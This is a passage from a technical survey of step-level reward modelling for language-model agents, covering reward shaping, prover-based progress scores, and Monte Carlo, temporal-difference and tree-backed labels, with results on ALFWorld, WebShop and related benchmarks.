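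*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a well-known failure from 1998. Two researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and the rider learned to ride in circles. If the reward had been based on a potential, the rider would have lost whatever it had gained each time it returned to where it started.

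The progress scores in the table fit the theorem if $\Phi$ is the chance of success during the attempt and zero once it has ended. The last step then receives 1 from the environment and 0 − 0.60 from the change in potential, which gives the +0.40 in the table. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

It is easy to overlook that the potential must be zero at the end of an attempt. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that shaping adds $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the total reward for an attempt of $N$ steps. The starting potential is the same for every attempt from that state, but the final potential depends on what the agent did. In the paper's example, one end state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. For any discount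 factor above about 0.1, the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward. Language model agents can have this problem because developers often stop them after a fixed number of steps. If the forum agent ran out of steps just after pressing "back", its progress scores would sum to +0.20, rewarding a failed attempt. Setting the final potential to zero changes the last score from +0.25 to −0.35 and the total to −0.40, the same as for any other failure.

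The theorem identifies which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but not which ones help an agent find it sooner. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem and adds nothing. A potential equal to each state's value under the best policy would make good actions obvious at once, but computing it requires having solved the task. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) wrote that the question of which rewards speed up learning had been "left largely unanalyzed". They analyzed it using the reward horizon, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. They designed an algorithm whose need for experience grows exponentially with this horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. A useful step score therefore gives accurate feedback early. A potential that overrates the settings page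 would satisfy the theorem but still slow the forum agent down.

Practical training methods also depart from the theorem's assumptions. *TACO* (2026) uses potential differences to reward tool use, but it applies the scores to whole attempts, then normalizes them within each group using GRPO, and its potential only approximates the value of a state. It describes the theorem as support for the design, not as a guarantee for the whole method.

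### Whose chance of success?

Promise and progress both depend on the policy that acts after the step. For example, two shopping agents might each be able to use a search box or browse by category. The weaker agent writes poor queries, so it succeeds 30% of the time after opening the search box and 50% of the time when it browses. The stronger agent succeeds 90% of the time with search and 50% with browsing. Scores from the weaker agent's attempts are accurate for that agent, but training the stronger agent on them would steer it away from search. The same mismatch arises as a single agent improves during training. Choudhury therefore keeps each new policy close to the one that produced the reward model's data, and retrains the reward model between rounds.

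Setlur and colleagues identify two drawbacks of measuring the agent's own chance of success, the obvious choice for a step score. If the agent nearly always fails, that chance changes by close to zero at almost every step. Even when the agent sometimes succeeds, adding its exact advantages (how much each step changes that chance) to the outcome reward does not change the direction of the expected update, because the training algorithm already estimates those advantages from the outcomes. An accurate score can still make the updates vary less from one attempt to the next, but it does not favor any new behavior.

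Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress under a separate prover policy. The base policy $\pi$, the model in training, writes the steps. The prover $\mu$ tries to finish the problem from before and after each one, and the change in its success rate is the step's progress. Training then weights each step by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the prover.

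A good prover has to succeed after some steps and fail after others. A very strong prover can solve the problem even after a step that only restates the question, and a very weak one fails after any step, so both give scores near zero. For example, a prover that makes $K$ attempts with the base policy and keeps any correct one succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$, where $Q^\pi$ is the step's action value under the base policy. If two steps have action values of 0.10 and 0.20, the gap between them is 0.10 for the base policy. It grows to about 0.25 with $K=4$ and shrinks to about 0.03 with $K=32$.

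Experiments on competition mathematics followed this pattern. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, search worked best when the prover made four attempts rather than two or 32. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice even for a 9-billion-parameter base model. Training with prover scores gave a test accuracy more than 7% higher than training with outcome rewards alone and was about six times as sample-efficient. A prover can therefore be weaker than the model it helps, as long as it separates good steps from bad ones and its ranking of steps does not differ too much from the base policy's.

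That last condition is necessary because the shaping theorem does not cover this method. Setlur and colleagues use potential functions to motivate scoring progress, but their update gives each step its own prover score without adding the scores of later steps, so the telescoping argument no longer applies. As a result, the update may make the base policy less likely to take a good action if the prover can't exploit it.

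Choudhury tried a similar mixture on ALFWorld, giving equal weight to the agent's action values and the advantages of a reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time. With 10,000 rollouts and no reference policy, the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. With the mixture, training was much steadier and the success rate reached 82%. This is encouraging evidence that the mixture helps agents, but the reference policy's values came from 70,000 rollouts, so the extra data may explain much of the gain.

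### Random results and hidden information

Xi and colleagues' method of calculating progress, as the change in action value since the previous step, fails in random environments. With no intermediate rewards and no discounting, the previous action value is the average value of all the states that the action could have led to, so the difference becomes

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A(s_t,a_t) + \big(V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_t) \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}]\big)$$

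Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, call the advantage "skill" and the term in brackets "luck". Luck averages to zero over many repetitions, but in a single attempt it can be larger than the advantage.

Hidden information has the same effect as randomness. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of four drawers and the agent has time to open two. Opening the first drawer has an action value of 0.50, the agent's chance of finding the mug. If that drawer is empty, the chance falls to 1/3, because the agent can open only one of the three remaining drawers. All three are equally good choices, so the next step has an advantage of zero. Xi and colleagues' formula gives it about −0.17, which penalizes a sensible action because the previous drawer was empty. Subtracting the estimated value of the state the agent actually reached, rather than the previous action's value, corrects this.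 The correction matters most in environments such as tau2-Bench, where the agent can't predict what a customer will say.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive an advantage that remains valid in random environments and needs no step labels. They compare a model after reinforcement learning, $\pi^*$, with the reference model from which that training started:

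$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Earlier work interpreted this ratio as a reward, which is valid only if transitions are deterministic. Interpreting it as an advantage removes that restriction. The equation is exact only if training found the best policy under the penalty. The advantage is also defined by the reward used in that training, which may differ from success at the current task.

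### Exploratory steps

Every definition has trouble with steps that an agent takes to find something out. A data analysis agent may guess a column name and learn the real names from the error message. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* found that general-purpose process reward models penalized such steps even in attempts that ended with the right answer. Using these models to choose among several attempts worked no better than taking the most common answer. The paper's own reward model separates mistakes that the agent can correct from those it can't.

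Penalizing clearly undesirable behavior can also reduce performance. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) trains an agent to answer questions by querying a knowledge base. Its developers tried subtracting 0.2 for each query that timed out or used a relation the agent had never seen in its results, capped at 0.5 in total. Final performance fell whether they applied the penalties throughout training or only in the second stage. They suspect that the penalties discouraged exploration that could still have led to the right answer.

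Hindsight can distort labels for both promise and progress. Suppose developers label the opening of an empty drawer by running the agent onward from that point. Every continuation starts with the agent knowing that the drawer is empty, so the label is 1/3, down from an initial 0.50 chance of finding the mug, even though the choice was as good as any other. Over many houses, the mug is in the chosen drawer a quarter of the time, and the labels average 0.50. But a reward model trained on only a few houses may learn to score searching as bad.

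The value of exploration also depends on how the agent uses the information. An agent that ignores error messages gains nothing from a failed query, so a progress score based on that agent gives the query no credit. A score based on a prover that reads the message would give the query some credit.

A more cautious approach is to score some steps as neither good nor bad. Fan and colleagues use a neutral label for reasonable steps with little effect, although the models they tested as judges often confused neutral steps with errors. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyze remote-sensing data, starts from the outcome advantage and sets it to zero for some steps of successful attempts. If the attempt has a positive advantage, its mistaken steps get zero so that training does not reinforce them. If the attempt has a negative advantage because it took too many steps, the steps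 that corrected a mistake get zero so that training does not discourage recovery. However, these zeros don't teach an agent to prefer a search that reveals something over one that doesn't.

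## Training a step-level reward model from the agent's own attempts

The environment provides only the final result of an attempt, not the promise or progress of each step. To train a process reward model (PRM), developers first have to turn final results into a label for each step. Choudhury averages the results of attempts that share a step. Xi and colleagues combine each attempt's result with the reward model's own scores for later steps. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) branches new attempts off earlier ones and labels each step with the best result reached from it. These choices affect what the labels measure, how noisy they are and how many times the agent has to run.

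### Averaging attempts that share a step

Choudhury's procedure has four stages:

1. Run the current policy several times on the same tasks and record the trajectories.
2. Build a dictionary whose keys are pairs of a state and an action. Under each key, list the trajectories in which the agent took that action in that state.
3. Average the discounted rewards that followed.
4. Rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and train a language model to predict them.

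If $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of trajectories under a key, and $t$ is the step at which each one took the action, the label is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

The reward model $Q_\phi$ then minimizes the cross-entropy loss used for ORMs, except that the label can be any number from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. The loss is lowest when the model's score equals the label.

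Suppose the agent takes the mug from shelf 1 in five of its attempts, and three of those succeed. Without discounting, the label is 0.6. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 5} \approx 0.22$, so the true chance of success could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 96 such attempts. Choudhury's smaller experiments used 10,000 attempts on a training set of 3,257 games, or about three per game if spread evenly. Labels from so few attempts are very noisy, and Choudhury blames this noise for the unstable training in those experiments.

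Averaging results under shared keys removes less noise than it seems to. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on the five results 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 separately has the same effect as training five times on 0.6. The dictionary mainly changes how much weight each step gets. Most of the noise reduction has to come from the reward model, which learns to give similar scores to similar steps in different games. A step the agent took only once is therefore still useful when labeled with the attempt's final result. This matters because the state includes the whole history, so two attempts share a state only if all their earlier actions and observations match.

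Another approach is to return to the state after each step and run several new continuations from there, as *Math-Shepherd* did for mathematics. Its soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds, so three successes in five give a soft label of 0.6 and a hard label of 1. Hard labels are less noisy for good steps, but they measure the chance that at least one continuation succeeds, not the chance that a given one does. With 16 continuations, a step with a 20% chance of success gets a hard label of 1 about 97% of the time, and a step with a 60% chance nearly always does, so hard labels barely distinguish the two. Setlur and colleagues found the same problem with provers that are too strong.

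The agent's weaknesses also cause errors in both labels. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that sampled continuations can reach a correct answer by an invalid route, and one such continuation is enough for a hard label of 1. The survey also warns that estimated values can be too low, which leads a search to discard promising paths.

### Predicting values or ranking actions

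Choudhury's agents use the reward model only to compare actions, both in training and when choosing what to do. This suggests training it on comparisons too. For each state in which the agent tried several actions, Choudhury formed pairs whose average results differed by at least a margin $\delta$. The reward model then minimized the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(Q_\phi(s,a_1) - Q_\phi(s,a_2)\big)\big]$$

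where $a_1$ is the action with the better average and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability.

With 70,000 attempts, the two losses gave similar results on ALFWorld. This surprised Choudhury, because judging an action against its alternatives seems easier than scoring it on an absolute scale. Choudhury suggests the reason may be that discarding states the agent visited only once left a smaller dataset.

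Label noise is probably also part of the reason. Suppose two actions both succeed 60% of the time and the agent has tried each five times. Their observed success rates will differ by at least 0.4 in about a third of cases, so even requiring a wide margin keeps many pairs whose order is due to chance. The result still suggests using the absolute loss when few states recur, but it doesn't show that rankings are no better in principle.

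### Learning from later predictions

Xi and colleagues run the agent 16 times on each task and never restart it partway through. Their labels use temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction toward later predictions as well as toward the final result. Let $M_t$ be the reward model's current score for step $t$. The temporal-difference residual is the change in score from one step to the next, plus any reward:

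$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from step $t$ onward, giving less weight to later ones, and the label adds this sum to the previous score:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k} \qquad\qquad \hat{Q}_t = M_{t-1} + \hat{A}_t$$

The label for the last step is simply the outcome reward. That reward also has to replace the model's score in the last residual, since adding the two would count a success twice. With $\gamma = 1$, the formulas reduce to a rule that works backward from the end:

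$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\,M_t + \lambda\,\hat{Q}_{t+1}$$

Xi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. The next table shows the rule applied to the agent that posts a forum comment. The scores are made up to represent the output of a partly trained reward model.

| Step | Current score | Label if the attempt succeeds | Label if it fails | Label if it succeeds, with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
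| Logs in | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Clicks the wrong button | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Presses "back" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Posts the comment | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In a single successful attempt, the wrong click gets a label of 0.95, higher than the label for logging in. The model learns that the click was bad only if it also sees attempts in which the click led to failure. A lower $\lambda$ gives more weight to what the model has learned from those attempts.

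The final result has a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the label for step $t$. Xi and colleagues limited WebShop attempts to six steps, so the result has a weight of at least 77% in every label there. In a 20-step attempt, its weight in the first step's label is only 38%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the standard trade-off between bias and variance. Monte Carlo estimates, which average complete results, are unbiased but have high variance. Temporal-difference labels have low variance but are biased, because they rely on predictions that are wrong at first. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Bias is the usual concern with temporal-difference methods, although Xi and colleagues describe the concern as high variance. A reward model that starts out underrating logins will produce labels that underrate them too, and the error shrinks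 only as final results correct it.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared robotics reward models trained on the two kinds of label. On one set of simulated tasks, the models had almost the same squared error, 0.06 with temporal-difference labels and 0.05 with Monte Carlo labels. But on a measure of how consistently the scores changed over time, the temporal-difference model scored 0.87 and the Monte Carlo model 0.24. A model's scores can be accurate on average and still jump around within an attempt, which is a problem if the model is meant to judge single steps.

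### The joint loss on promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train the model on promise and progress together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \beta\big((M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term penalizes a wrong score and the second penalizes a wrong change in score, with $\beta = 1$. The second term is zero if the model scores two consecutive steps 0.1 too high, but 0.04 if it scores one of them 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. The loss is therefore higher for errors that change from step to step than for a constant offset.

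Removing the second term from a 3-billion-parameter reward model lowered performance on the agent tasks under every sampling strategy that Xi and colleagues tried. They conclude that capturing progress is important. The arithmetic suggests another explanation. With $\gamma = 1$, the backward rule implies that

$$\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1} = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat{Q}_t - M_{t-1}\big)$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for the change in score is only a twentieth of the gap between the new label and the previous score. If the model's scores are accurate, this target averages a twentieth of the true progress. The second term would then mostly discourage sharp changes in score between steps. This smoothing can help when labels are noisy, but it also shrinks the drop in score at a fatal mistake. An experiment that varied $\lambda$ and $\beta$ together could distinguish between the two explanations.

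Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with Monte Carlo labels. For the Monte Carlo version, they took one attempt per task and ran 16 continuations after each step. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 attempts.

| Task | Tokens sampled for Monte Carlo labels, relative to temporal-difference labels | Score with Monte Carlo labels | Score with temporal-difference labels |
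|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9 times | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8 times | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.5 times | 65.0 | 74.7 |

The evaluation used 100 WebShop tasks and 90 BabyAI tasks, so differences of one or two points could be chance. The Monte Carlo version also used the hard rule, which with 16 continuations gives nearly every decent step a label of 1. The comparison therefore changes both the source of the labels and the labeling rule, and soft labels might have removed the difference. It still shows that, for agents, labels from complete attempts can be about as good as labels from fresh continuations, with roughly half the sampling or less.

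The saving in steps should grow with the length of the task. If an attempt has $n$ steps, 16 continuations after each step take about $16 \times n(n-1)/2$ further steps, while 16 complete attempts take $16n$. The ratio is about $(n-1)/2$. For a five-step attempt this is 2, close to the 1.9 measured on WebShop. It rises to 9.5 for 20 steps and 24.5 for 50.

### Backing up values through a tree

QLASS begins with an agent trained to imitate expert attempts. For each task, QLASS builds a tree whose root is the instruction and whose other nodes are steps, with the expert's own attempt as one branch. The agent starts new attempts from nodes in the tree and runs each one to the end. QLASS stops expanding a branch if it ends with zero reward. To save compute, Lin and colleagues expand only the early steps, to a depth of three in WebShop, six in ScienceWorld and eight in ALFWorld.

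The final rewards sit at the ends of the branches. Working back toward the root, each earlier step gets the value of its best successor:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

The maximum covers only actions in the tree. Lin and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 and rescale the values in each tree to run from 0 to 1. They then train a language model with an added output layer to predict the rescaled values by minimizing squared error.

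In ALFWorld, where an attempt either succeeds or fails, this is the hard rule with a discount. Before rescaling, a step that is four steps from the nearest success gets 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, whether one continuation in ten succeeded or all ten did. The label depends on the length of the shortest known route to success and ignores how likely the agent is to find it. Rescaling by tree also makes scores hard to compare across tasks. If the best purchase in a WebShop tree has a reward of only 0.4, the last step of that attempt still gets a label of 1.

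The next table gives average rewards, multiplied by 100, for agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model. ETO is an earlier method that applies DPO to pairs of whole attempts. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to the test cases.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of experts | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
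| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Best of six attempts | 67.9 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 82.8 |

At each step, the QLASS agent samples several actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value. The published algorithm can also run several attempts and keep the one with the highest true reward, as the best-of-six baseline does. That makes best-of-six the fairest comparison, since imitation and ETO don't use the true reward at test time. QLASS beats it by 2.4 points on WebShop and by 13 to 16 points on ALFWorld.

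Lin and colleagues also trained the starting agent on 1,000 WebShop demonstrations instead of 1,938. QLASS scored 67.3, compared with 47.1 for best-of-six sampling and 21.7 for imitation. But ETO scored 66.7, so step labels can't explain much of how well QLASS does with fewer demonstrations.

### Best route or average route

Researchers have not yet settled whether to back up the best result or the average one. Lin and colleagues compared three kinds of label on the same trees, using each to generate training data for the agent. Labels from the best successor worked best, followed by averages of the final rewards, which did slightly better than copying the final reward to every step.

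Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. Their method merges a task's attempts wherever they pass through the same state and computes each state's value from how often the agent took each action there:

$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here $\mu$ and $P$ are the observed frequencies of actions and of next states, and $V$ is 1 at success and 0 at failure. Suppose the agent reaches the microwave by different routes in two attempts, but heats the mug in only one. Plain averaging gives one route a 1 and the other a 0, although neither route caused the difference. Backing up the value of the shared state gives both routes 0.5, before discounting.

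With a 7-billion-parameter agent, this method reached 96.9% success on ALFWorld, compared with 90.1% for GraphGPO, which scores steps by the shortest observed route to success. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, replacing plain averages with fully backed-up values raised success from 93.0% to 96.1%. Computing the values requires no extra runs and takes well under a second per update. Ren and colleagues use the values to train the agent directly, but they could also serve as labels for a reward model.

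Both findings may be right, because the agents use the scores differently. The QLASS agent compares several actions before each move, so it can follow a good route that it would rarely take unaided. Ren and colleagues' agent acts without such help and has to produce the route itself, so how often it succeeds matters more. The best-successor rule has a further problem in environments with random results, where it gives a risky action full credit for one lucky result.

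### Bias, variance and cost

The next table compares the methods on a ten-step task. It counts the agent's steps, which account for most of the compute when a language model has to write out its reasoning at each one.

| Source of the label | What the label estimates | Main error | Agent steps per task | Needs resets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over shared steps, 16 attempts | The current agent's chance of success | High variance, since few steps recur | 160 | No |
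| Soft label from 16 continuations per step | The current agent's chance of success | Moderate variance, with a standard error of up to 0.125 | 730 | Yes |
| Hard label from 16 continuations per step | The chance that at least one of 16 tries succeeds | Overrates weak steps | 730 | Yes |
| Temporal differences, 16 attempts | The current agent's chance of success | Bias from the model's early scores | 160 | No |
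| Best successor in a tree | The best result found so far | Overrates rare or lucky routes | Depends on the tree's width and depth | Yes |

The methods that need less compute also label more varied data. They label all 160 steps in sixteen complete attempts, while the continuation methods label only the ten steps of the original attempt. A reward model that has to generalize to new tasks may gain more from many noisy labels than from a few precise ones.

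### When states do not recur

Averages and pairwise comparisons work best when attempts pass through the same states. How often this happens depends on which states count as the same. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) matches steps by the current environment state and ignores the history. With eight attempts per ALFWorld task, more than 65% of states recurred. Many of the early repeats came from agents going in circles or issuing invalid commands.

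Grouping steps by current state alone can mix situations with different values, such as standing at the cabinet with a hot mug or a cold one. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured the resulting bias by comparing these groups with groups whose steps also shared the same history. The stricter groups gave more accurate estimates but were rare and small. The method therefore computes an advantage at several lengths of shared history and gives more weight to the longer matches.

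Differences in wording can also hide matches. "I'll check the fridge" and "The fridge seems likely" may lead to the same command. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, convert each action to the command that the environment executes before counting. They also correct estimates that rest on few visits. In their example, one action succeeds in six of seven attempts and another in its only attempt, so raw averages favor the action with a single trial. They instead use

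$$\tilde{\mu}_{a} = \frac{n_{a}\,\bar{G}_{a} + \kappa\,\bar{G}}{n_{a} + \kappa}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times the agent took the action, $\bar{G}_a$ is its average result, $\bar{G}$ is the average over all actions in that state, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\kappa = 5$, the estimates change from 0.86 and 1.00 to 0.86 and 0.90. The lucky action still ranks first, but by 0.03 instead of 0.14, and a modest margin would exclude the pair from a ranking dataset.

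If almost nothing recurs across the agent's attempts, as on live websites with changing content, temporal-difference labels are the natural choice. Copying the final result to every step also works in this case and is a useful baseline.

### When the environment cannot be reset

To sample fresh continuations or build trees, developers must return the environment to the middle of an attempt. In a deterministic text game, they can restart the game and replay the recorded actions without calling the language model. Coding agents change files and running processes, so their developers need snapshots. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's sandbox while the agent waits for the language model, restores it in milliseconds and can start several copies from any saved point. *Planarian* (2026) covers both local and remote state.

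Restoring only part of an agent's state can make labels wrong without any visible error. In one task in *Returning to Development States* (2026), the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. Agents that resumed from a full snapshot solved the task in four of five attempts, while agents that resumed from the source files alone never did. Labels based on the source files alone would have applied to a different state from the one the agent had reached.

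Branching can be a poor use of compute even when resets are reliable. On 25 difficult command-line tasks with matched budgets, independent retries solved 17 and a search over snapshots solved six. The experiment tested search rather than labelling, but two of the reported causes would also affect exploration trees. The search split its budget among too many branches, and it had only weak signals of which states were worth more attempts.

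Even when the environment can be reset, the agent may be too slow to play out many continuations. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model needed three to six seconds per step, so it used a random policy to play the continuations instead. In the number puzzle 2048, this produced more than 1,000 continuations in under three seconds. The labels then measure how well a random player would do, which is informative in a game where random moves still score points. On a web task such as posting a specific forum comment, random clicks would almost never succeed, so nearly every label would be zero.

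If running extra actions takes too many resources, developers can ask a model to judge the actions without executing them, as *PRO-CUA* (2026) does for agents that operate a web browser. If there is no final result to label, they can use Choudhury's InversePRM, which learns step scores from expert demonstrations.

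## Training from demonstrations, comparisons, checklists and judges

Labels from the agent's own attempts require many runs and a reward for each result. Repeated runs may be unacceptable on a live website. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that tries eight times to book a flight and ends up with tickets it can't refund. Other tasks, such as negotiating with someone, have no rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. In either case, developers can instead use an expert's demonstrations, comparisons between whole attempts, written checklists or the judgment of another language model. Some of these sources still depend on an outcome reward, so they help when labels are scarce but not when success is impossible to check.

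### Inferring a reward from an expert

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy the expert's action in each situation the expert met. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward under which the expert's policy scores higher than any other. The agent then trains on that reward, including in situations the expert never met.

Done directly, this takes two nested loops, because every candidate reward needs its own trained agent. In InversePRM, Choudhury avoids the outer loop by writing the unknown reward in terms of action values:

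$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action that the current policy samples in that state. Subtracting the value of the next step leaves only the reward for this step.

InversePRM repeats three stages:

1. Run the current agent and add its transitions to a pool that also holds those of all earlier versions. The expert's transitions form a separate pool. For every transition in both pools, draw a new next action $a'$ from the current agent.
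2. Train $Q_\phi$ as a classifier that separates the two pools.
3. Train the agent to choose actions with a high $Q_\phi$, while keeping it close to its previous version.

With $\Delta = Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma Q_\phi(s',a')$, the classifier minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\big]$$

(The published formula has a plus sign before the second term. This must be a misprint, because it would train the classifier to label the agent's transitions as the expert's.) Suppose heating the mug has a $Q_\phi$ of 1.2 and the agent's next action has a $Q_\phi$ of 0.2. With $\gamma = 1$, the difference is 1.0, and the classifier gives a 73% probability that the transition came from the expert.

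All of the agent's own steps go into the negative pool, even though many are good. This does less harm than it might seem to, because where the agent and the expert behave alike, the classifier can't do better than 50%, which corresponds to a reward of zero, so the reward concentrates where they differ. The resulting $Q_\phi$ adds up how expert-like the rest of the attempt will be. It can rank actions in one state, but it is not a probability of success and gives little indication of whether an attempt will succeed.

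Choudhury took 10,000 demonstrations from an expert model with 8 billion parameters, which an earlier project had trained with feedback from GPT-4o. The other agents in the next table have 3 billion parameters. The rows for outcome labels refer to Choudhury's AgentPRM.

| Agent | Success on unseen ALFWorld tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 63.4% |
| Starting agent for both reward models | 64.9% |
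| Outcome labels, after one round | 73.9% |
| Outcome labels, after two rounds | 85.8% |
| InversePRM, after one round | 82.8% |
| InversePRM, after two rounds | 86.6% |
| Expert | 91.0% |

Choudhury attributes InversePRM's large advantage over imitation to recovery. An imitator sees only the expert's states during training, so it doesn't learn how to recover once it leaves them, while InversePRM lets the agent practice from its own mistakes. Compared with training on outcome labels, InversePRM mainly learns faster, and after two rounds the two methods differ by one task out of 134. InversePRM also remained well behind the expert on tasks involving two objects, with 64.7% success compared with 94.1%.

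The experiment does not show how well the method works with human demonstrations, which are usually fewer and less consistent than 10,000 samples from one model. The algorithm keeps whichever version of the agent does best on validation tasks, so it needs a way to measure success, but not a reward for every training attempt. StepAgent, which Zhang describes, also infers step rewards from demonstrations, and makes the tasks harder as the agent improves.

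### Step scores from comparisons of whole attempts

An implicit reward model learns step scores without demonstrations or step labels. It needs only to know which attempts were better. The score of a step is a log-probability ratio of the same form as the one that Oh and colleagues interpret as an advantage:

$$r_\phi(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

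Here $\pi_\phi$ is a language model trained to favor good attempts, and $\beta$ scales the score. If $\pi_\phi$ gives an action twice the probability that the reference model does, the score is about $0.69\beta$.

The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probability under both models, so they cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum over steps. Training on whole attempts therefore also trains the step scores. In a method called iStar, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use pairs of attempts at the same task. For a better attempt $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, the loss is

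$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \tau^+} r_\phi(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} r_\phi(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

This is the DPO loss applied to trajectories. Suppose two attempts take the same steps until they find the mug, and then only one heats it. The shared steps contribute equally to both sums and cancel, so this pair changes only the scores of later steps. But it raises the scores of all the later steps in the better attempt. If the agent also opened an unnecessary drawer after heating the mug, that action gains credit until it appears in the failed attempts of other pairs.

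iStar updates the reward model and the agent in turn, using the same attempts for both. The reference model is the agent's previous version, so the scores keep up with the agent. Alongside GRPO's usual advantage, $A^E$, iStar computes a second one, $A^S$, by normalizing the step scores across all steps in the group. It then trains the agent on $A^E + \alpha A^S$.

The next table gives results for 7-billion-parameter agents, averaged over three runs. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck permanently. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. PRIME computes implicit scores for each token. GiGPO, from Feng and colleagues, compares actions taken from the same environment state.

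| Method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 77.4 ± 1.1% | 86.3 ± 0.6% |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 80.1 ± 1.7% | 85.6 ± 2.8% |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8% | Not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9% | 85.9 ± 2.6% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8% | 91.7 ± 1.2% |

iStar clearly improves on outcome rewards in both environments, but its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the variation between runs. It also matched plain RLOO's WebShop score with about half the training.

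Results depend heavily on how the step scores enter training. In a single WebShop run, RLOO alone reached 76.6%. Adding the step scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, while computing a separate advantage for each gave 89.1%. On VisualSokoban, the environment's own step rewards gave 87.5%, compared with 93.0% for the learned scores.

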